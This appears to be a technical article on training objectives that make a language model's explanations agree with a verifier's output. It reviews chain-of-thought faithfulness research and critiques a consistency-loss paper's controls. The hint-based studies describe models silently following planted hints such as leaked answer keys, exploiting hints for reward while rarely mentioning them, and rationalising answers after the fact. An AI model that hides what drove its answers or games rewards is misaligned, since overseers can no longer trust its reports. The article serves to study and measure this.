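# Training objectives for explanations that match a model's verified output

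## What a matching explanation is and what a faithful one is

People often ask a language model for both an answer and an explanation of that answer in ordinary prose. For some tasks, another program, called a *verifier*, can check the answer. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a game engine evaluates a position, and a test suite runs code against known cases. The part of the response that the verifier has checked is the *verified output*. The explanation may come before or after it, usually goes unchecked, and can contradict it. Researchers have tried to prevent such contradictions with training objectives that act on either the model's internal states or the words it writes.

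Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, gave a model the code for selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining element and swapping it into place. The model attached structured claims to the code: running time O(n²), meaning the work grows with the square of the list's length; memory O(1), meaning a fixed amount beyond the list itself; and a verdict of "correct". All three agreed with the verifier. The accompanying prose was fluent but described a different function. It read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as O(n), proportional to the list's length. Its memory figure was correct because summing a list also takes O(1).

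Calling this explanation "wrong" runs three relations together. An explanation can be *true* of its subject. It can agree with the verified output, which makes it a *matching* explanation. And it can reflect what actually led the model to its output, which makes it a *faithful* one. As a description of selection sort, the prose about summing a list is false, and it does not match. On faithfulness the example is silent. Ananthula and Kumarappan use "unfaithful" for prose and claims that refer to different algorithms, and they say plainly that they have not traced the computation behind the answer. (They also trained the model on mismatched explanations by design, so the slip itself is no surprise.)

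A matching explanation can differ greatly from a faithful one. Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime, and an arithmetic program checks the answer. Since 221 is 13 × 17, the right answer is "not prime".

| Model's answer | What led to it | Explanation | True? | Matching? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not prime | Every earlier example in the prompt had the answer "not prime" | "221 is 13 × 17." | Yes | Yes | No |
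| Not prime | The same habit | "221 is divisible by 3." | No | Yes | No |
| Not prime | The same habit | "No number from 2 to 14 divides 223, so 223 is prime." | Yes | No | No |
| Not prime | A botched test for divisibility by 3 | "221 is divisible by 3." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prime | Trial division that stopped at 11 | "None of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 divides 221, so it is prime." | No | Nothing to match: the program rejects the answer | Yes |

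The explanation "221 is 13 × 17" is correct, but the model did not use the factors to reach its answer. One way to test this would be to keep the same prompt and ask about 223, which is prime. If the model still answers "not prime", the earlier examples are probably determining the answer. The sentence "221 is divisible by 3" appears twice in the table beside the same answer, but it is faithful in only one case. The difference lies entirely inside the model, so neither a reader nor a verifier could find it by examining the text.

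The explanation of the wrong answer is mistaken, but it would help anyone repairing the model because it shows exactly where the trial division stopped. A training signal that rewarded only agreement with the arithmetic program would make the model less likely to write such an explanation.

A true explanation can also fail to match the verdict, because verifiers check only what their makers thought of. If a test suite doesn't include an empty list, a function that crashes on one can still pass. An explanation that warns of the crash is then true but contradicts the verdict "correct".

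### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility depends on the reader, so an explanation can be plausible without being true, matching or faithful. The prose about summing a list, for example, would look plausible to anyone who had not seen the code.

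Jacovi and Goldberg worried that researchers were treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gives a milder example. A model correctly answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, on the basis that she is a singer. If the model then cites the number of albums she has sold, its explanation is unfaithful even if the figure is accurate.

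"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" gives two guidelines that apply to training with verifiers. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they don't already know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they wouldn't need an explanation. The second is that an evaluation of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers supplied from outside, because an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A verifier supplies such answers, so even close agreement with it can show only that an explanation matches, not that it is faithful.

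They also asked the field to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a far more complicated process, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which the two diverge. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still separates faithfulness from plausibility in the same way, and adds that researchers have to rely on proxies because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly.

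### Reporting an influence and depending on a text

"What led the model to its output" can mean two things. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *explanatory* faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model made its decision, from *causal* faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the explanation.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the explanatory kind with a character called Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why Jordan does this, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". The experimenter then inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late, and the model switches to "to take credit". Nothing else in the question has changed, so the word caused the switch. A faithful explanation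 mentions the word, perhaps by noting that concealment fits taking credit better than generosity. An explanation of the new answer that still describes Jordan as a generous colleague is unfaithful. The model may write its explanation after it has answered, since the test measures only whether the explanation reports the word's influence.

Causal faithfulness also requires the explanation to come before the answer, as it does in a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write first. This order is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model can write its reasoning first but reach its answer independently of it, and that reasoning written after the answer may still be faithful. Even when the answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out something that shaped it. For example,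 the word "secretly" could tilt a chain of thought towards taking credit without ever appearing in it.

### Why models need training for this

In an experiment published in April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a remark by the user, an answer key in the question's metadata and what looked like leaked grading code. Whenever a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

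Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader criterion for acknowledgment. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. A rough keyword count also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation than the reasoning trace contains.

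Newer models still have this problem. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models by an automated research system at Redwood Research, found that every model still follows incorrect hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them more often than most and rarely mentioned them, although the judge saw only a summary of these models' reasoning. All such rates call for some caution. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that they vary with the classifier that scores the text, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

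The failure also occurs without artificial, planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it ignored the hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little between continents, and again answered no. Each argument is presentable alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and found reasons afterwards. Across 4,834 pairs, this pattern was rare in the best models (0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning) and fairly common in the worst (13.49% for GPT-4o-mini).

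There are simpler remedies than a new training objective, but the evidence for them is poor. One is to ask the model to disclose what influenced its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. In all 15 models they tested, the chain of thought was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the sign came through the tool. They then instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two routes in how often models silently followed the preference for seven models, and widened it for four. But in four of the seven, silent following of cues in the user's message had increased. Telling the models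 that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

Waiting for larger models looks no more promising, because in Young's data the number of parameters a model uses for each token explains about 7% of the variation in disclosure. Rewarding only right answers also seems inadequate. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this kind of training raised disclosure modestly and then stopped helping, and that models which learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training on explanations written by people makes a model write more like people, which favours plausibility but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

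These experiments concern faithfulness. The reason to train a model to *match* is simpler. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict text and never compares its explanation with the verifier's result, so the two will agree reliably only if some part of the training makes that comparison.

### What training changes

A model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token. An output layer converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is that hidden state and *W* is the output layer's table of numbers, the probabilities are softmax(*Wh*), where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

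Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that govern all these computations. It uses a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that played no part in computing the loss has a gradient of zero, so that loss doesn't change it. Much of the disagreement over how to train explanations is about which weights the gradient should reach.

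A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan's probe averages the hidden states across the explanation and predicts the verifier's result from that average. If it succeeds, the result is *decodable* from the hidden states, but this does not mean that the model uses the result or will write it down. Researchers normally train only the probe and leave the model unchanged. They can also backpropagate the probe's error into the model, which changes the hidden states.

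Developers can train a model's explanations directly through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In *supervised fine-tuning*, training raises the probability of each token in example responses that developers supply. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Developers can prepare matching explanations in advance for fine-tuning, because a verifier's result for a given piece of code stays the same whichever model reads it. They cannot do this for faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues note that faithfulness depends on the particular model's own decisions, so examples that are correct for one model may be wrong for another, or for the same model later in its training.

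The training objectives fall into two families. A *hidden-state loss* is computed from the model's hidden states, usually through a probe, and its gradient flows back into the layers that produced them. A *token-level objective* directly raises or lowers the probability of the words in the explanation, either by training the model to imitate reference text or by rewarding text the model wrote itself.

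## Training hidden states to predict the verifier's verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan call their hidden-state loss *verifier-coupled reasoning*. It trains the hidden states of an explanation to predict the verifier's verdict, which they hope will make the explanation and the verified output be about the same thing. Besides the code experiment, they tried it on a synthetic task, formal proofs, Go positions and fact-checking.

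### From hidden states to a loss

Each training example is a single sequence containing, in order, a context (such as a theorem and a candidate proof), an explanation, and a short *claim* that gives the verifier's result, such as "verifies" or "fails". The developers run the verifier beforehand and store its result, *y*. In most of the experiments, the explanation also comes from the dataset, so the model learns by *teacher forcing*, meaning from given text rather than text it generated itself.

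Suppose the explanation has *n* tokens, with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. *Mean pooling* averages these states into one vector, *z* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n*. The probe, a single linear layer called the *consistency head*, then gives a probability for each possible result, *p* = softmax(*Az* + *b*), where *A* and *b* are the head's weights. The consistency loss is the same logarithmic loss as in next-token prediction, applied to the probability the head gives to *y*.

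The full training loss adds this to two other terms:

L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which trains the model to write the explanation and the claim. L_claim supervises the claim directly and applies only in some settings. In the Go experiment, for example, an extra output learns to predict the win probability from the hidden state at the claim's position. L_cons trains the consistency head and, through it, the model. The developers choose the two weights, λ_claim and λ_cons, and λ_cons was 0.5 in all the experiments below.

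The gradient of L_cons reaches *z* first and then divides equally among the explanation's tokens. Each hidden state receives *A*ᵀ(*p* − *e*)/*n*, where *e* is a list with a one in the place of the correct result and zeros elsewhere, so a word that reveals the verdict receives the same gradient as a comma. The gradient then passes down through the layers. It also reaches the states computed for the context through *attention*, the mechanism by which each token's hidden state draws on those of earlier tokens.

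The model can lower this loss either by encoding what the words of the explanation imply or by storing information from the context at the explanation's positions, regardless of the words there. The head's accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Swaps and patching

A *counterfactual swap* can show whether the head relies on the explanation's words or on the context. The experimenter keeps the context, replaces the explanation with one written for an example with a different result, and checks the head's prediction. If the prediction changes to the new explanation's result, the head depends on the words, but if it stays the same, the information came from the context. The same test works on the model's written claim.

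In one of the smaller experiments, a two-layer model learned to produce an explanation and a number, and the consistency head picked the right bin for the number every time. Ananthula and Kumarappan call this their strongest coupling result. But when they swapped the explanation, the head kept the original label in 100% of cases instead of adopting the new one. By their definitions, this means the explanation's hidden states held the label, but its words had not supplied it.

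*Activation patching* intervenes directly on a model's hidden states. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the second prompt while replacing some of the states with the saved ones. If the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those states carry the identity of the landmark, and the model uses it. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where the information travels.

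Copying states from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether those states are *sufficient* to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether they are *necessary*. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because disabling one then changes nothing and a test of necessity misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result concerns only the difference between the prompts used and may not hold for other prompts.

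### Controls with an untrained head

The head's accuracy with and without the consistency loss looks like strong evidence for the method in three of the four settings.

| Setting | Model | Possible results | Head accuracy with the loss | Head accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Two layers, trained from scratch | 8 | 100% | 8.8% |
| LeanCheck (proofs) | Pretrained GPT-2 | 2 | 100% | 51.0% |
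| KataGo (Go) | Four layers, trained from scratch | 10 | 81.1% | 25.1% |
| FEVER (fact-checking), head sees evidence only | Four layers, trained from scratch | 3 | 44.0% | 49.8% |

The comparison is fair only if the control's head was trained, and in at least two settings it wasn't. Ananthula and Kumarappan set the weight of the consistency loss to zero for the LeanCheck controls. Their description of the KataGo runs lists which outputs receive a gradient, and in the controls the head that predicts the win-rate bin isn't among them. An untrained head keeps its random starting weights, so its accuracy provides almost no evidence about the hidden states it receives.

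The KataGo figures support this. Two control runs with an untrained bin head scored 25.1% and 1.6%. The two most extreme bins together hold about 56% of the positions, so a head that always chose one of them would score around 28%, and one that always chose a rare bin would score close to zero. Ananthula and Kumarappan are less explicit about the synthetic and FEVER controls. But the synthetic controls scored between 3.9% and 8.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, which also looks like the output of random weights. The FEVER control beat the trained head.

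A fairer control would freeze the model trained without the consistency loss, fit the same linear head to its pooled hidden states, and test that head on new examples. Only the gap between this probe and the jointly trained head would measure what the loss added. The gap might be small, since *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden states of reasoning models trained without such a loss. Ananthula and Kumarappan did not fit such a probe.

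Controls with random labels scored 41% on LeanCheck and 16% on KataGo. These results confirm that a head trained on noise fails, but they don't show what a properly fitted head would detect in an ordinary model.

### The synthetic task

Each sequence in the synthetic setting is built around one of eight *latent states*, categories that determine both the explanation and the claim. The model is tiny, with two layers and 64 numbers in each hidden state. In the main run, it trained on 5,120 examples for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. By the end of training, every main variant wrote the right claim 100% of the time, with or without the consistency loss.

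Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the control model, trained without it, had stopped using the explanation. The evidence from this run supports that conclusion, since the control's written claim never followed a swapped explanation. But in a harder run, where explanations for different states shared about half their tokens, the control's written claim followed the swap 100% of the time. That model plainly depended on the explanation, even though its head's score of 4.69% would suggest otherwise.

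Another check paired each explanation with a random claim at test time, and accuracy fell to about one in eight. Any classifier, even one that had memorized every template, would score one in eight against labels drawn at random from eight, so the drop does not support Ananthula and Kumarappan's interpretation that the head had not memorized templates.

Patching gives the better evidence here because it measures the written claim and so doesn't depend on whether the head was trained. The experimenters saved the hidden states of an explanation with latent state A, ran the model on a sequence with latent state B, and overwrote the states at the explanation's positions with the saved ones. They then checked which claim the model wrote next.

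| Training | Claims that switched to A, patched after the first layer | Patched after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss | 31% | 0% |
| Head pools the explanation | 89% | 0% |
| Head pools the full sequence | 75% | 0% |
| Head pools earlier tokens only | 73% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the architecture. Information can move from the explanation to the position where the model writes the claim only through attention, and there is no attention after the last layer. In the Go experiment, and perhaps in the others, the consistency head pools the last layer's states. The loss therefore acts on vectors that cannot themselves affect the claim, although its gradient also changes the earlier layers that produce them.

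The difference after the first layer is large (57 of 64 pairs for the best variant, 20 of 64 for the control), which suggests that the consistency loss changed how the model computes its claim. However, each variant was trained only once, and the position that produces the claim had already attended to the unpatched explanation in the first layer. If the model got all the information it needed there, the patch would not change the claim, even if the claim depended entirely on the explanation. So the loss may have made the model depend more on the explanation, or only made it use the explanation in later layers.

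### LeanCheck and the wording of explanations

LeanCheck takes its verdicts from the proof checker Lean. Ananthula and Kumarappan generated 1,000 training examples from six templates for very simple theorems, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. For the examples that Lean should reject, they damaged a correct proof in one of seven ways, for instance by citing the rule for multiplication for a theorem about addition. The model, a pretrained GPT-2, received the theorem, the proof and an explanation, and its only task was to predict Lean's verdict. With the consistency loss, the head predicted the verdict correctly on all 200 test examples, whether it pooled the explanation, the proof or the whole sequence.

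They then paired proofs with explanations that contradicted them. For example, one theorem assumes *p* and *q* and concludes "*p* and *q*". Its correct proof was paired with an explanation written for a failed one: "A proof of p alone does not prove the conjunction p and q." A head that pooled the explanation predicted "fails". Across 200 such pairs, this head's predictions matched the explanation 100% of the time and the proof 1% of the time. A head that pooled the proof did the reverse.

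This result is clear but limited. The head has learned to predict the verdict an explanation implies, not whether Lean accepts the proof, even though the proof appears earlier in the same sequence and attention could have carried that information forward. A developer might use such a head to flag explanations where its prediction differs from Lean's actual verdict, but it provides no evidence that the explanation reflects the model's understanding of the proof.

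The perfect scores result from how the explanations were made. Ananthula and Kumarappan drew them from a pool of four paraphrases per type of theorem for accepted proofs, and five per type of damage for rejected proofs. There are about sixty wordings in total, each tied to one verdict, so a program that only counted words could probably do as well as the head.

The same problem affects their *minimal pairs*, pairs of examples that differ in one line of the proof. The head's verdict changed correctly in every pair. They say the two examples in a pair share an explanation, but in the pair they print, the explanation is positive for the accepted proof and negative for the rejected one. A head that pools the explanation could get that pair right from this difference alone.

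*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives a way to detect this kind of success. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between a probe's two scores is its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Although the probes did about equally well on the real task, the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states, because that probe could have learned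 almost any labelling.

For LeanCheck, the equivalent would be to assign each of the sixty or so wordings a fixed random verdict and train again. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can usually divide sixty points in any way. The head would therefore probably learn the random verdicts as well as it learns the real ones, and selectivity would be near zero. The random-label run doesn't test for this if it drew a new verdict for each example, because the same wording would then appear with both verdicts and have no fixed verdict to memorize. The risk of memorization is also greater with a consistency loss than with an ordinary probe, because the loss can change the whole model in ways that make memorization easier, while an ordinary probe is trained on fixed hidden states.

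*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorization. This is a fair criticism of using control tasks to study grammar, but it matters less for LeanCheck, where the aim is to rule out memorization.

A control can also target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching with a hidden state would succeed. States from early in the chain of thought succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other,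 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In LeanCheck the obvious shortcut is the wording, and one way to remove it would be to write explanations whose vocabulary doesn't depend on the verdict.

Even a probe with perfect accuracy can be relying on such shortcuts. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to distinguish different kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed the effects of each question's source, its number of options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

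The LeanCheck models' written claims improved much less consistently than the heads did. The claims were right 64% of the time with a head that pooled the explanation, against 51–52.5% in the controls. They were right 91.5% of the time with a head that pooled the proof, and 99% with one that pooled the whole sequence. But they were also right 77.5% of the time with a head trained on random labels, more often than with the correctly labelled head that pooled the explanation. With one run per variant, it is hard to say how much of the improvement the consistency loss caused.

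The patching results are similar. Replacing the explanation's hidden states shifted the score of the head that pooled them by 11.6, compared with almost nothing in the controls. But that head's input is the average of those states, so replacing them was bound to change its score, and the heads in the main controls were untrained. The same patches shifted the model's own score for the written claim by 5.3 in the trained model and by 6.1 and 3.7 in the two controls. When Ananthula and Kumarappan subtracted the effect of patching random tokens, the shift was larger in the trained model (9.8) than in the two controls (5.4 and 5.1), but it was larger still (10.7) in a variant whose head pooled the wrong part of the sequence.

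### Go positions and a label in the text

KataGo, a strong Go program that estimates each side's chance of winning, was the verifier for 3,748 positions from 954 games. Its estimates of Black's win probability were sorted into ten bins of ten percentage points. A four-layer model trained from scratch received the stones on the board, a commentary and a claim naming the bin. The consistency head predicted the bin from the commentary's hidden states with 81.1% accuracy. This result is less impressive than it would be if the commentary were ordinary prose about the game, even though ten graded categories are harder to predict than Lean's two verdicts.

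Ananthula and Kumarappan give two incompatible accounts of where the commentary came from. In one, it consists of real reviews from the Go Teaching Ladder, where strong players comment on weaker players' games, and the example they print is of this kind. In the other, they used those reviews only in experiments with larger models, and the small model's commentary came from templates that "incorporate stone balance, center-of-mass control, and KataGo-derived win probability". If the second account is right, the text contained the quantity the head had to predict, and the head may have done little more than extract it.

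Another result from the same experiments makes this more likely. GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters, learned to predict the same ten bins, along with other properties of the position, from data with human reviews, and reached 31.5%. The comparison is rough because GPT-OSS had only about 1,000 training examples, against 3,373 for the small model. Still, it would be surprising if a four-layer network trained from scratch understood Go commentary so much better.

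The separate output for the exact win probability looks even better, with a correlation of 0.994 with KataGo's estimates, but the control without the consistency loss reached 0.995. A network this small is unlikely to learn to evaluate Go positions so precisely from a few thousand examples. The output uses the hidden state at the claim's position, and if that position holds the token naming the bin, the hidden state already contains the win probability to within ten points. Guessing the middle of the correct bin would give an average error of about 2.5 points if win rates are spread evenly within it. The actual errors were 2.8 points with the consistency loss and 2.7 without.

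When the experimenters swapped the commentary, the trained heads predicted the new commentary's bin in 52–55% of cases and the original position's bin in about 14%. The heads' predictions therefore depend more on the commentary than on the board. In roughly a third of cases the prediction matched neither, so conflicts between board and commentary seem to disrupt the predictions more often than they did in LeanCheck.

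### Fact-checking and what evidence alone can reveal

FEVER is a dataset of short statements, each with a passage of evidence and a label: supported, refuted or not enough information. The evidence takes the place of an explanation, which this setting lacks. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained on 50,000 examples and tested on 5,000, using a pretrained GPT-2 and a four-layer model trained from scratch. In both models, a head that pooled only the evidence was correct about 44% of the time. In the model trained from scratch, a head that also had access to the statement was correct 99% of the time.

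They interpret this as a trade-off, in which the evidence-only head is less accurate but isolates real sensitivity to evidence. That is doubtful because the evidence comes before the statement, and in these models a token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens. The evidence's hidden states therefore contain no information about the statement. Without that information, the head can't determine whether the evidence supports or refutes the statement, so any accuracy above one in three must come from regularities in the passages, such as features typical of insufficient evidence.

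The swap test has the same weakness. In the stricter version, the experimenters kept the statement and changed only the evidence, and the pretrained model's head predicted the new label 46% of the time. This head does not take the statement as input, so that figure is its ordinary accuracy on another passage. Ananthula and Kumarappan also highlight a comparison between 46% and a control's 34%, but these figures come from two different models. On the standard swap, the pretrained model scores 46% against 35% for its control, and the model trained from scratch scores 39% against 34%.

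The 99% figure is also puzzling. Statements in FEVER give away some of the answer. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators often made false statements by adding a negation, so phrases such as "did not" predict the label "refuted". BERT, a pretrained language model, predicted the label from the statement alone with 61.7% accuracy. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for the related model RoBERTa, and 88.9% when it also saw the evidence. A model with 16 million parameters and no pretraining should not reach 98.4% from the statement alone, as this one did.

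Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the high scores to shortcuts in the statement. But when they kept the statement and changed only the evidence, the head that pooled the full sequence switched to the new label 98.2% of the time. It could not have done this from the statement alone. Perhaps the pooled text included the label at the end of the sequence, or training and test examples overlapped. A leak into the head would not fully explain the results, because the same model also wrote the right label 97.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the control. Until someone finds the cause, we can infer little from the contrast between 44% and 99% about how the model treats evidence.

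### Information that is present and information that is used

If later experiments fixed these problems by using varied explanations, a probe fitted to a frozen control, and a proper control task, a high score would show that the loss put the verifier's result into the hidden states. It still wouldn't show whether the model uses that result when it writes.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials where a model had written the wrong value. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance, so the model often had the correct answer available when it wrote a wrong one.

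*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the model's hidden states into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with an established probe for whether a statement is true, and by how strongly each affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

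A consistency loss might do better than an ordinary probe here, because it changes the model and could in principle train it to rely on what the head detects. But the loss doesn't require this, since it can be low whenever the average of the explanation's hidden states points in the right direction, even if only the head responds to the features that produce that direction.

The choice of layer also matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but patching those states had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The synthetic task repeated the last-layer result, with perfect decoding but last-layer patches that never changed a claim. The pattern was most extreme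 in the code experiment, where the heads averaged 98.6% accuracy on twelve properties of the code while the model kept describing the wrong algorithm.

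## Why the text can stay wrong when the hidden states are right

The explanation that described selection sort as summing a list comes from Ananthula and Kumarappan's code experiment. It is their clearest case of a consistency loss succeeding while the written explanation is wrong, and they conclude that a loss on hidden states "has no lever on generation". The mathematics supports a weaker claim, that such a loss can change the words a model writes but doesn't favour words that match the verified output. The experiment can't show how much this matters in practice, because another part of the training taught the model the wrong explanations.

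### Twelve properties of a function

The experiment used 60 templates to generate 3,000 short functions. Each template supplied the correct values of twelve properties, so it served as the verifier. The properties included the function's running time, the type of algorithm, its most important operation, whether it changes its input and whether it contains a bug. The experiment trained a GPT-2-style model for 20 epochs on sequences of code, explanation and claims, with λ_cons set to 1. Twelve consistency heads, one per property, took the average of the explanation's hidden states as input.

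| Property | Possible values | Head accuracy with the loss | Head accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key operation | 7 | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Type of algorithm | 7 | 99.0% | 13.4% |
| Time complexity | 6 | 98.6% | 19.8% |
| Correctness | 5 | 99.2% | 38.8% |
| Changes its input | 2 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Mean of all twelve | | 98.6% | 28.6% |

Ananthula and Kumarappan infer that the loss helps most with fine-grained properties, and that a model can partly learn the simple ones from the code alone. But the control heads again look untrained. Uniform guessing would average 22% across the twelve heads and do best on the properties with the fewest values. Heads trained on random labels averaged 56.2%, presumably because they had learned the most common value of each property. Against this fairer baseline, the gap shrinks from 70 points to 42. The 98.6% is also easier to reach than it looks, because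 the 500 validation functions apparently came from the same 60 templates, so recognizing the template would be enough to predict all twelve values.

The prose was much worse. In a manual review of 20 explanations, none described what the function did. The result was the same without the consistency loss and with random labels. A custom tokenizer that worked in whole words had partly garbled these explanations, so Ananthula and Kumarappan repeated the experiment with GPT-2's standard tokenizer and 19 reconstructed templates. The prose was then fluent, and the model wrote its structured claims correctly about 98% of the time. But it explained a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, as a search for the longest palindrome in a string, and a test for prime numbers as a binary search.

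In a further run, the explanations gave the right time complexity about 18% of the time, whereas guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time. The shortfall could be chance if only a few dozen explanations were scored. It would also be expected if the model had learned to describe some other function, because explanations chosen for not fitting the code would be right less often than a guess, while explanations merely unrelated to the code would be right about as often.

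### Two attempts to rule out other causes

The model may have been too weak to write good explanations. To test this, Ananthula and Kumarappan compared a pretrained GPT-2 with an identical network trained from scratch, using three random seeds for each. They scored the prose with BLEU-1, which measures how many of its words also occur in a reference explanation. They had earlier made the same comparison with one seed and the standard tokenizer, and got different results.

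| Model | Consistency loss | Text overlap, one seed | Text overlap, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Yes | 0.294 | 0.191 |
| Pretrained | No | 0.296 | 0.182 |
| From scratch | Yes | 0.286 | 0.183 |
| From scratch | No | 0.407 | 0.178 |

In the single-seed run, the from-scratch model's overlap was 0.407 without the loss and 0.286 with it, which would mean the loss made the text worse, but the three-seed run shows no such difference. The gap of 0.12 between two individual runs could easily be noise, since scores for the from-scratch model with the loss had a standard deviation of 0.047 in the three-seed run. However, overlap was lower throughout the three-seed run, which suggests that it used a somewhat different task and didn't simply repeat the first run. BLEU-1 is also a crude measure here, since an explanation of summing a list shares words such as "list", "time" and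 "complexity" with an explanation of sorting one.

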